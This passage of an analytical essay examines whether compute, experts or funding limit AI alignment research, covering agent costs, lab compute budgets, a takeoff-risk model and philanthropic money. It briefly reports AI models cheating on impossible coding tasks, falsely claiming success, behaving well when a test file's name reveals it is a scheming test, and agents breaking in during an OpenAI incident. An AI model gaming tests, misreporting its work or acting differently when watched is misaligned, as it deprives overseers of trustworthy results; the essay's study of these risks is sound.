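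Some projects could use much more compute. The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem wrote about six billion tokens in just under two weeks, 20 times as many as Resolution's. At Resolution's cost per token, the project would have cost $2.7 million, or about $70 million if it had run for a year. This shows that agents can turn a lot of compute into correct mathematics, but it is unclear whether alignment research has many problems of that kind.

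A k between a few hundred thousand dollars and a few million seems reasonable today for work with a reliable automatic check. At $2 million each, 100 experts could use $200 million of compute a year. None of these cases supports a figure that high for fuzzy research, where an expert has to judge every result.

### Why cheap agents can leave money idle

Cheap agents may seem to favour funders with big budgets, who could run many of them. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents working in parallel could do months of research in hours. Running a thousand agents continuously at $22 an hour each would cost about $190 million a year. If one expert could make good use of them all, k would be about 100 times higher than the April estimate.

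If $18,000 is enough for a successful project, a small foundation or a university department can pay for it. Wen and colleagues write that they have far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. Since agents cost so little, money can't be the main obstacle. Someone first has to turn each direction into a problem that agents can work on, with data, a score and some protection against cheating.

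Prices may also be low because the easier problems get solved first. OpenAI reported that its model Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics using roughly $2,000 worth of tokens. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the model had failed on other major problems and that the company had not spent much on any of them. The next ten could cost far more, or the model might be unable to solve them at any budget.

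Alignment experiments will probably become more expensive too. The August agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* points out that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them. A week-long test on one GPU uses 336 times as much GPU time as a half-hour test. Money could then limit even teams that can easily afford today's experiments.

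The evidence for premise 2 therefore covers only small budgets. In both experiments, scores rose as the agents worked longer, but the main runs used fixed teams of nine and five agents. The April score of 0.97 also left almost no room for improvement. It is still a guess whether ten times the money would have produced much more research.

### Mistakes that reviewers are likely to miss

Extra agents are of little use if nobody can tell which of their results are right. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' work may be harder to check than people's. One is that developers train agents partly on human approval, which teaches them to avoid mistakes that reviewers notice. The mistakes that remain are therefore more likely to be ones reviewers miss.

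Agents can also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. For example, an agent that writes a test for scheming might save it in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model under test could then read the name and behave well. A reviewer who checks only the logic of the experiment might miss this.

Reviewers already have reason to be suspicious of current models. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29 percent of the time. They accept that many such errors are still easy to catch, but they worry about harder tasks, where the correct answer is less obvious.

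Combining test results is also difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten tests has a 30 percent chance of missing a scheming model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If they share a flaw, perhaps because the model recognises every test of that type, the chance is still 30 percent. Agents with the same training are likely to repeat each other's oversights. A larger budget can buy a hundred tests instead of ten, but an expert has to work out how much the extra tests add, which is harder when there are more of them.

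In most sciences, researchers can correct such errors later, when a prediction fails. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this may not be possible in alignment, because developers who trust a mistaken safety assessment could deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

Someone also has to decide what the agents should measure. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates experiments from conceptual research into what to aim for and how to tell whether a method has achieved it. Agents should soon be able to run many of the experiments. Designing the measures is often the hardest part of empirical research, and Cotton-Barratt groups it with conceptual work because agents have no reliable signal of progress to learn from. If the measures are poor, extra spending could even do harm, because an agent that optimises hard for a flawed alignment score may leave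 a model less aligned than a researcher's best guess would have.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* makes the broader objection that institutions are the main obstacle, so we cannot assume alignment research will speed up as models become more capable and more dangerous. If that is right, better agents will not raise k much until organisations can act on what the agents find. The failed transfer to Claude Sonnet 4 may be a small example, because a second attempt would need Anthropic's training system and staff who thought it worth their time, however many agents a funder had paid for.

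### How far agents can take over the checking

The strongest reply is that agents could learn to do evaluation too. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested this with a verifier, a program that judges whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. Starting from a blank prompt, an AI agent built a verifier about 70 percent as good as a human expert's in 5 percent of the time. When it started from the expert's best version, it found further improvements.

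Gains like that would raise k. But someone has to supply trustworthy judgments to check a verifier against, and even simple judgments can be wrong. The same researchers reviewed 30 attempts that annotators for another test had marked as successful, and found that eight were failures by their own guidelines. Deciding whether a model is honest is harder than deciding whether it has finished a task on a computer, and people would probably disagree about it more often.

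*Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful about research that resembles biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of judging results. Companies that want to automate those sciences will face many of the same evaluation problems and will have commercial reasons to solve them. Alignment researchers could then borrow the solutions. The essay also cautions that mistakes in other fields may be less harmful than mistakes in alignment, and that the solutions may arrive after much of the time for alignment research has passed.

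Resolution plans to make checking easier by combining theory with experiments, so that a false result has to pass both checks. It expects most of its impact to come from automation and intends to buy "lots of tokens". But its founders write that models lack the best researchers' judgment about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. They also say that funders have money they can't spend, partly because too few experienced researchers are available to help found new teams.

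## Frontier labs as owners of the compute and the models

The companies that sell tokens from the best models also do alignment research, and they decide what to sell and what to keep for their own researchers. This matters for premise 3 of the case for governments, which is that the relevant compute can be bought.

### What a lab pays for its own tokens

In October 2026 Anthropic published the registration statement that companies file before selling shares on the stock market. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company earned $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of the year and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers. That is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue.

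An outside researcher pays the dollar. The tokens for Resolution's week of mathematics cost an estimated $135,000, and a lab with Anthropic's average costs could have produced them for about $20,000. (This is a rough comparison. The average covers subscriptions and discounted contracts as well as tokens at list price, and it leaves out the cost of developing the model.)

A dollar of cash spending gets many more tokens inside a lab than outside, but the full cost to the lab is probably close to the price outsiders pay. Anthropic says that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, so a customer would probably have bought the tokens that its safety researchers use. When the researchers use tokens that would sell for a dollar, the lab spends 15 cents to produce them and gives up the dollar of revenue.

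The labs have less of an advantage in GPUs, since they rent many of the ones they use. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity from SpaceXAI, a rival developer. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered. This is good evidence for premise 3, because it shows that a buyer with enough money can get chips even from a competitor. Anthropic presumably pays less per GPU than a university would, but a government that bought on the same scale could expect similar terms.

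Lab researchers can also work on a model before anyone outside can use it. In Anthropic's August study, an agent prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. An outside group could have paid for the agent but would not have had the early version to train.

### How much of the compute goes to safety

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use, while paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the total.

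The share that goes to safety is much less certain. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute. If that share held for the whole half-year and applied to the full $5.93 billion, safety research used about $360 million of compute in six months. That is roughly ten times the size of the Alignment Project, the British government's fund for outside researchers. Even if the true figure were a third as large, it would still exceed the fund's total budget.

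But the estimate covers a single week and relies on labels that Anthropic describes as best-effort. Labelling is difficult because safety and product work overlap. For example, an experiment that stops a coding agent from deleting a customer's files could count as either. Anthropic also manages its compute as one pool and doesn't plan it by workload, so an auditor may have no detailed accounts to check.

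Other labs are even harder to assess. Gan collects estimates that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, but has no figure for its safety research. Six AI and chip companies promised internal controls and independent audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, but Gan points out that the accord does not set an amount of compute for safety.

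### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to 20 percent. It got its compute from the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs between budgets. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The newsletter Tech Brew later relayed a New Yorker report that the team had received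 only 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. And it covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so OpenAI could have kept the promise and still given safety a small share of its total compute. If a lab's compute doubled every six months, a fifth of its 2023 compute would be little more than 1 percent of the total two years later.

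The Superalignment case is one of the clearer examples of compute limiting safety research. The team had about 25 people, and one source said that the lack of compute had held up its more ambitious ideas. The case also shows that a lab can own plenty of compute while its safety researchers have too little, because they have to compete for it with every other team. According to Kahn's sources, when the co-founder Ilya Sutskever left, Superalignment lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its allocation.

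### What a lab gives up

Managers have commercial reasons to refuse such requests. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic brought in almost $7 for each dollar it spent on compute to serve customers. If it had moved $100 million of this compute to safety, it could have lost up to about $680 million in revenue. The actual loss would probably have been smaller, because a company would give up its least profitable business first.

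A lab can also move compute from capability research to safety research. This doesn't reduce its revenue immediately, but it delays the lab's next model, and a rival may win customers in the meantime.

Gan compares the two sources in a model of one lab during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it surpasses top human experts in every field. At full speed, the lab puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers, and finishes the period in 18 months. A regulator wants to minimise the probability of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI, while limiting how much service customers can lose and delaying no capability by more than 12 months.

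The danger at any moment is

Hazard = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

- State risk is the danger per month of having a model at the current level of capability.
- Step risk is the danger that comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks.

The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, calculates that a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent.

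Extra safety compute has diminishing returns in the model. Half of the learning at full speed needs no dedicated compute, because the lab learns from studying the models it has deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If the lab triples that share from 5 to about 15 percent, knowledge accumulates only 36 percent faster. This still reduces the hazard considerably by the end of the 18 months, to 12 percent of what it would be with no safety knowledge, compared with 21 percent if the share had stayed at 5 percent.

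### Taking compute from customers or from research

If a lab moves compute to safety research from capability research, safety researchers have more time before each new capability arrives, whereas taking it from customers leaves the schedule unchanged. The delay also has drawbacks, because people live with each dangerous model for longer and wait longer for the finished one.

In Gan's baseline, compute taken from research reduces the hazard by 25 percent more than the same amount taken from customers. Whether this justifies the delay depends on what happens to the research compute once the lab has finished. If customers can use all of it immediately, their share jumps to 95 percent, so they lose a lot with each month of delay, and it is better to take the extra safety compute from them. If customers can't use more than their original 45 percent, they lose little from delay, and capability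 research should contribute too. The threshold between the two answers is a customer share of 63.5 percent.

In the main case, customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. The lab can then put at most about 15 percent of its compute into safety at a constant rate, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. The probability drops to 51 percent if the lab instead starts with more than a third of its compute on safety and falls back to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. This works better because knowledge gained early reduces risk for the rest of the takeoff, and customers lose less because the early models are less useful to them.

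With a starting risk of 25 percent, the same approach lowers the probability to 14 percent. The model cuts cumulative hazard by about half in both cases, so the second result is not independent support for the first.

Gan presents these numbers as the consequences of one scenario, not as estimates of the real risk. The 75 percent figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that figure to 40 percent. The table shows the main result under other assumptions, with customers supplying the extra compute in every case.

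| Assumption | Probability at full speed | Probability with early safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 51% |
| Lower starting risk | 25% | 14% |
| Much lower starting risk | 10% | 5% |
| More productive safety research (a pause would reduce the risk to 30%) | 75% | 43% |
| Less productive safety research (a pause would reduce the risk to 50%) | 75% | 58% |
| A takeoff period of 36 months | 75% | 25% |

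All of these results assume that the danger ends with the takeoff period. When Gan assumes instead that it continues, a constant allocation with the same cost to customers leaves a 99 percent probability of catastrophe.

Who should give up compute also depends on assumptions. If capability research takes more than 64 percent of the lab's compute, slowing it is the cheaper option no matter how much customers can use later. In Anthropic's accounts for early 2026, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and from this Gan concludes that safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the share for research could be below 64 percent. The conclusion can also reverse if extra services are worth more or less to customers than Gan assumes.

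An outside funder could spare the lab this choice by paying for more compute. To raise safety's share of compute from 5 to 15 percent at a company of Anthropic's size, the funder would have had to supply about $870 million worth in the first half of 2026. In Gan's scenario, the lab's compute doubles every six months, so the funder's contribution would have to double too.

### Buying chips when they are scarce

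A funder can only buy computing capacity that exists and that nobody else has reserved. Anthropic lists chip shortages and delays in connecting data centres to electricity among its risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. The company bought some of its current capacity 12 to 18 months in advance.

According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, estimates of Anthropic's future computing commitments range from $518 billion to $807 billion, partly because the higher figure includes spending that may never happen. For about 80 percent of the lower figure, Anthropic either cannot cancel the commitment or must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity.

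Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced labs together probably used less than half, leaving the rest for other buyers. It also warns that the top labs may take a much larger share within a few years.

A new buyer's effect on the price of compute depends on its size. Today, 100 experts might direct $200 million a year, which is about what Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI every two days. A purchase this small would hardly affect the market.

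A government purchase of tens of billions might raise the price of compute. In an invented example, if a government wants 5 percent of a fixed supply and other buyers reduce their use by 0.5 percent for every 1 percent increase in price, the price must rise by 10 percent. The government and every other safety funder then pay the higher price. If the labs are among the buyers who cut back, they must choose between serving fewer customers and doing less research, as Gan describes. The price increase should shrink as suppliers build more, but chips and power connections limit how fast they can build.

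At the scale of today's automated projects, a compute shortage is therefore more likely to delay a safety funder than to make its money useless. This would change if k rose tenfold or more and governments tried to buy enough compute for the whole field at once.

### Models that are not for sale

Access to models is a different problem because the owner can refuse it. Resolution's founders expect that some of the most capable models will not be widely available until long after labs have developed them. A lab may be unwilling to share such a model with a group that has not invested heavily in security, or unable to share it if someone else has a say in who gets access.

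Gan notes that Anthropic has limited the initial availability of some models and delayed the release of others so that its safety measures could keep up. It also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

Money can help an outside group meet a lab's conditions. To use invented figures again, if adequate security cost $10 million a year, that would be five times the entire budget of a $2 million group but only a tenth of a $100 million budget. Resolution wants to be large partly because many projects can share the same security. The cost of security favours big funders, or at least funders willing to concentrate their money in a few organisations. But even a very secure group still needs the lab to agree.

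Some research also needs more than tokens. A researcher who buys tokens can give a model instructions and read its answers, but to retrain the model freely or examine its internal activity, they need its weights (the numbers the model learned in training) or help from people who have them. The April test on Claude Sonnet 4, for example, relied on Anthropic's own training system. A lab may refuse this access even to an outside group that buys millions of dollars' worth of tokens from it.

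### What open-weight models can replace

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough GPUs can run, retrain and examine them. Users of these open-weight models don't need a frontier lab's permission, and they pay for the computing without the lab's markup. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by some months.

The delay may be acceptable when a funder wants agents to do research. The agents in Anthropic's April experiment used Claude Opus 4.6. Once an open-weight model is as good at this work, an outside group can run similar projects on rented GPUs whatever Anthropic decides. But the labs will have better agents by then. In Gan's scenario the takeoff period lasts only 18 months, so a group using models six months behind the frontier would lag by a third of that period.

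Open-weight models have some advantages over closed ones for research. One of the best methods in April relied on the strong model's internal activity, which buyers of ordinary tokens can't see. Small models were also enough for the August study of known failures.

Open-weight models are less useful for studying dangers that first appear in the most capable systems. By the time an open-weight model behaves in the same way, a lab may have been using its closed model for months. An open-weight model that was trained differently may also never develop the same fault. And developers could stop publishing weights if they decided the models had become too dangerous.

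So premise 3 is true for GPUs and, at a markup, for tokens from models on general sale. These are enough for most of the automated projects so far. The premise fails when the research needs an unreleased model or a lab's own training system. In those cases, a compute limit would favour the labs.

### Why labs may not use their advantage

The labs have reasons to spend heavily on safety, since a catastrophe would harm them too and customers want dependable products. Some of the work also requires their models. OpenAI says it devotes much of its alignment effort to methods that can keep pace with growing capabilities.

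Competition, however, makes it harder for safety teams to get compute. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to automate AI research. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. But he is a critic, the filing was meant to make the company look normal to investors, and Anthropic did accept at least one delay. Gan reaches a related conclusion from how the company uses its compute. Anthropic appears to sell less compute than its customers would buy so that it can keep some for research, which suggests that it values the research, including staying ahead of rivals, more than the lost revenue. If so, its safety team has to make a case for compute that the company already values above the market price.

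Some policy proposals aim to change this balance directly. The think tank IFP, for instance, suggests giving labs incentives to move resources into safety once their automated research passes set risk thresholds.

Competition may also narrow the kinds of safety research that labs do. Resolution's founders believe most of it has converged on too few approaches, nearly all experimental, and that even researchers who join a lab to try something else get drawn into more urgent work. OpenAI says labs have no special advantage in many kinds of inquiry, which is partly why it funds theoretical and conceptual research elsewhere. Much of that research can use ordinary tokens and rented GPUs, so an outside funder's money would achieve the most there.

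Resolution considered joining a lab, which would have made it easier to get models and meet security requirements. It stayed independent partly to keep its range of approaches, and partly because its founders thought it would be easier to raise the alarm from outside if they found only evidence that alignment is very hard.

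## Philanthropies: quick decisions and smaller budgets

Resolution could afford to stay outside the labs because Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, awarded it a grant of up to $160 million. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has directed more than $8 billion to global health, animal rights, AI safety and other causes since 2014, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That averages less than $700 million a year for everything it supports. Anthropic spent 13 times that annual average on compute alone in the first half of 2026.

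### What donors offered when experts were scarce

Coefficient Giving has the contacts and technical judgment that matter most when experts are scarce, because its grantmakers specialise in AI safety and know many of the researchers. They can support an idea before it has produced results, without waiting for a legislature to approve the money. They can also accept a high failure rate, since one useful method might justify a dozen failed projects.

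Donors can also pay for work that a lab would rather not fund. Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, gets its main income from a Coefficient Giving grant, so it can publish unwelcome findings about OpenAI without losing that money.

But grantmakers with this knowledge are scarce too. Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million. The much smaller Long-Term Future Fund made 135, averaging $38,000. A million-dollar grant to a well-known organisation may take no more work to assess than a small grant to a stranger, so a funder with plenty of money and few staff tends to favour large grants to people it already knows. Some researchers complained that funders relied on reputation and rarely examined the technical details.

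### A shortage that keeps moving

Money was easy to get in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was giving it away freely, and many people started projects or moved into the field. FTX collapsed that November. Some of the promised grants never arrived, and the new projects had to compete for funding from other donors.

This was the background to the claim in 2023 that money had become the tighter limit on alignment grants. Some people in the field instead thought the largest funder had money to spend but too few grantmakers to assess applications. Both could have been true, because applicants would still be short of money if nobody had time to assess them.

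By 2026 the shortage had shifted again, to the experienced founders whom Resolution described as hard to find. The main limit had changed at least twice in four years, and donors' fortunes strongly influenced each change. Agents could make compute the next limit, but a large gift or a fall in GPU prices could end that shortage within months.

### Resolution's case for one large organisation

Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn, and from the UK AI Security Institute, where Resolution's head, Geoffrey Irving, had been chief scientist. They wanted to pursue several lines of theory and experiment at once. Any of these could fail, but they hoped one success would give developers more confidence in a system before training it.

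Resolution argues that separate small groups pursuing the same ideas would share results too slowly. If groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they get six exchanges, as many as researchers in the same building can have in a week.

The founders' own fields illustrate what they hope to gain. Timaeus's research might show at what point in training to intervene, but not what behaviour to aim for. Work on scalable oversight, which seeks ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, might supply that target, and could in turn benefit from a better account of what models are likely to learn. Neither line of research has to succeed completely if each fills a gap in the other.

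Automation should also take less work per team in a large organisation. Someone has to build the software that runs the agents, checks one model's work with another and tracks the results. A five-person group might spend most of its time on this, whereas a large organisation can build the software once and share it among all its teams. The founders also expected a single organisation to raise money more easily than a collection of small ones.

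One drawback is that a large nonprofit could settle on too few approaches, as Resolution says the labs have done. To address this, Resolution proposes giving a handful of research directors considerable freedom over their subjects, hiring and team culture.

Hiring is a harder problem. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of senior researchers by recruiting people who might have founded other groups, and it has no plans to train those who still need a lot of mentoring. Moving an expert from Timaeus to Resolution adds nobody to the field, but it still helps if the expert can direct more compute at Resolution, because that would raise k. Some recruits do come from outside the field. Daniel Murfet, one of the founders, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics for alignment research.

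### Six weeks to a grant

The grant has a base of $108 million, with another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the organisation needs. Resolution says the process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now.

Six weeks is fast, even under the forecasts that most alignment work will happen within a period of six to twelve months. That delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the period. But Coefficient Giving was dealing with well-known researchers, one of whom had just helped run a public alignment fund. An unknown team with an equally good plan would probably have waited longer or received much less.

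Turning the grant into research took longer than awarding it. In August, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that Resolution had merged with Timaeus, found offices and hired almost 30 people, but was still looking for someone to run its operations. Resolution's week of machine-checked mathematics came in October, about four months after the launch.

The conditions on the last $52 million closely match N × k, the formula for what a field can absorb. Hiring raises the number of experts, and a greater need for compute suggests that each can use more. Neither condition measures the quality of the research. The Apollo Research member who called for $100 million grants wanted spending to grow only while a proxy for safety kept improving. Coefficient Giving's conditions are easier to check and harder to game than such a proxy, but Resolution could meet them by hiring well and running many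 agents on unproductive problems.

Resolution will spend part of the money on pay well above academic and nonprofit levels, though it won't match the equity that labs offer. It also plans to buy tokens, as well as GPUs for small and medium-sized experiments but not large training runs. A small part of the base will go to outside alignment researchers and shared infrastructure for the field.

The grant is large for a nonprofit, but spending on compute could use it up quickly. If 30 people each directed $2 million of compute a year, the $160 million would last less than three years, even before salaries. At the October project's rate of about $7 million a year per person, it would last nine months.

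Resolution originally hoped to raise $100–150 million, and wants to be ready to raise at least ten times as much if it can show that many automated projects succeed in parallel. That would be $1 billion or more, at least an eighth of what Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014, so Resolution expects to need a mix of funders.

### Earlier gifts of computing power

Philanthropies were paying for compute before AI agents could do research. The Center for AI Safety once offered researchers free use of 256 A100 chips, with staff to help them, though the cluster later shrank to 80. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, 256 chips would cost about $4.5 million for a year of continuous use, and 80 would cost $1.4 million. Philanthropic money also paid for computing hardware for Jacob Steinhardt's lab at the University of California, Berkeley.

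Gifts of computing time suited researchers who had ideas and time but could not afford to run large models. A funder could help many of them by buying machines and sharing out the hours, without choosing a research programme. But the machines mainly provided compute for experiments, since they could not run closed models such as Claude.

Resolution can divide its money between tokens, GPUs and salaries as agents improve. This is useful when nobody knows which will be scarce next year, but it leaves more to the recipient's judgment. If a researcher wastes a month on a shared cluster, someone else can still use the cluster the following month, whereas Resolution can't recover money it spends on useless tokens.

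### Fortunes from OpenAI and Anthropic

Much larger sums may be on the way. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that grew out of the original OpenAI, held shares and rights to shares in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that its assets exceed those of Harvard or the Gates Foundation. It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02 percent of the total. (In fairness, it had only $14 million at the start of the year, and the restructuring that gave it the stake came in October.)

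Its giving has since grown quickly. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in medical research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience". By December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

Only some of this money is likely to reach alignment research. The closest programme is AI resilience, which the OpenAI Foundation describes as support for practical technical solutions that increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. That could include alignment, but also defences against cyberattacks or engineered diseases. The programme shares a $25 billion commitment with the search for cures. Other funding is further from alignment. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163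 American nonprofits that provide local services, arts and journalism.

Anthropic's shareholders are the other source. The company went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares. Employees have also made pledges, which the company will match. Anthropic has also promised 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, these promises together cover roughly 20 percent of the company, or about $300 billion at its listing valuation.

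| Source | Value on paper | What limits its use for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | Nearly all in OpenAI shares; medicine and community programmes also have claims on it |
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion at the offer price | Voluntary pledges, which they can revoke |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion at $95 a share | The company still has to set out how it will govern the fund |
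| Anthropic employees' pledges and company matching | About $76 billion | Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |

The last two figures come from a TechCrunch estimate cited in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026). Two days after the listing, none of that money had reached a charity. The warning about the co-founders' pledges is from Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

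The Public Benefit Fund may do little for alignment research outside Anthropic. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that Anthropic keeps safety research in-house because the work has commercial as well as public value. Its main example of how the fund might be used is helping workers displaced by AI. It also mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits, so an alignment group could still get some of the money.

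The co-founders and employees may be more promising. Many have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good and regards AI as one of the main threats to humanity. The movement also supports work on poverty and animal welfare, and charities in both fields are preparing for the windfall. KSL quotes Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, saying "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Newly rich donors don't have experienced grantmakers of their own, and many will probably rely on the few who already exist.

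### Whether the money is independent of the labs

A donor can depend on a lab in two ways. The lab may control how the money is spent, or the donor's wealth may fall when the lab does badly.

The OpenAI Foundation has the closest ties to an AI company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) notes that the restructuring left the foundation in control of OpenAI's commercial business. The foundation could use that control to make the company safer, and might do more good that way than with grants. But if it paid for research showing that OpenAI's next model was unsafe to release, and the news reduced the company's value by 10 percent, the stake it held at the end of 2025 would lose about $17 billion, or 17 times what it planned to spend in a year.

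Anthropic's fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, so it is hard to see it as an outside funder. An employee who sells shares and donates the proceeds is much more independent. Once the shares are sold, the donor loses nothing if a grant leads to bad news for Anthropic, though former colleagues may still influence which research seems worthwhile.

Coefficient Giving is separate from the labs, but its founders were early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson said they moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. The nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic's shares rise, though.

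Selling the shares would be the simplest remedy, but donors could reasonably keep some. If AI advances faster than expected, alignment research will become more urgent, and AI shares will probably be worth more just when donors need the money. If the boom ends, donors will have less money, but GPUs may become cheaper and dangerous systems may take longer to arrive.

That works only if share prices follow the danger. They can also fall because interest rates rise or a rival wins customers. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, against an offer price of $83, but were below the offer price within a week, though its models had not become any less capable. OpenAI sought new funding at a $1.4 trillion valuation and had to settle for $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). It also postponed its stock-market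 listing, which probably makes the foundation's shares harder to sell.

When FTX collapsed, researchers who had hired staff because it had promised them funding lost the money at about the same time, and other donors could replace only part of it. A fall in AI shares could affect more funders at once, because the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's co-founders and many Anthropic employees all hold them.

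### How far donors could close the gap

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. If a tenth of this went to alignment research, the field would get $3.7 billion a year, enough to give 1,850 experts $2 million of compute each. The field would need far more experts, or a much higher k, before it could use any additional government money.

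The tenth is a guess, and donors are often slow to give what they intend to. But even 1 percent would be $370 million a year, enough for 185 experts at the same rate. Donors can therefore weaken the case for governments without matching a state's fiscal capacity, as long as they cover what the field can use. Resolution's grant alone is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, the British government's fund, though it has the advantage of going to one organisation, which its funder could assess once.

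That kind of grant could also relieve the shortage of grantmakers. Spending $3.7 billion a year would take about 2,800 grants at the average size of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2022, and 23 at the size of Resolution's. A handful of specialists could manage 23 grants, but each mistake would cost $160 million and might tie up dozens of researchers for years. The field would also depend on a few people's opinions about which ideas to scale up.

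Governments could still provide money that does not depend on AI shares. Tax revenue also falls in a recession, but a government can usually borrow until revenue recovers, while a foundation whose shares have lost half their value has to cut its grants or sell shares at a low price.

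## What governments can spend and how long it takes to become compute

Governments can borrow through a recession because lenders expect them to go on collecting taxes for decades. This is why they might outspend the other funders (premise 4). But it only gives them an advantage if they approve money for alignment research and turn it into compute before the research is needed.

### Where a state's money comes from

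A government can tax everyone within its borders, whereas a company has to persuade investors that it will make a profit, and a donor can give away only what they own. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, or $800 million an hour. A hundred experts might direct $200 million of compute in a year, which is about what the government spends in 15 minutes.

A state can also borrow money and spend it before the taxes come in. If it borrowed $10 billion for compute at 4.5 percent, it would pay $450 million a year in interest until it repaid the loan. Future taxpayers, who would also benefit from safer AI, would bear part of the cost.

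States can also pay for public goods that no company would fund. For example, a ministry can fund a proof that some popular training method is unsafe and release it for free. Few customers would pay for such a proof, and the companies that use the method might prefer not to see it.

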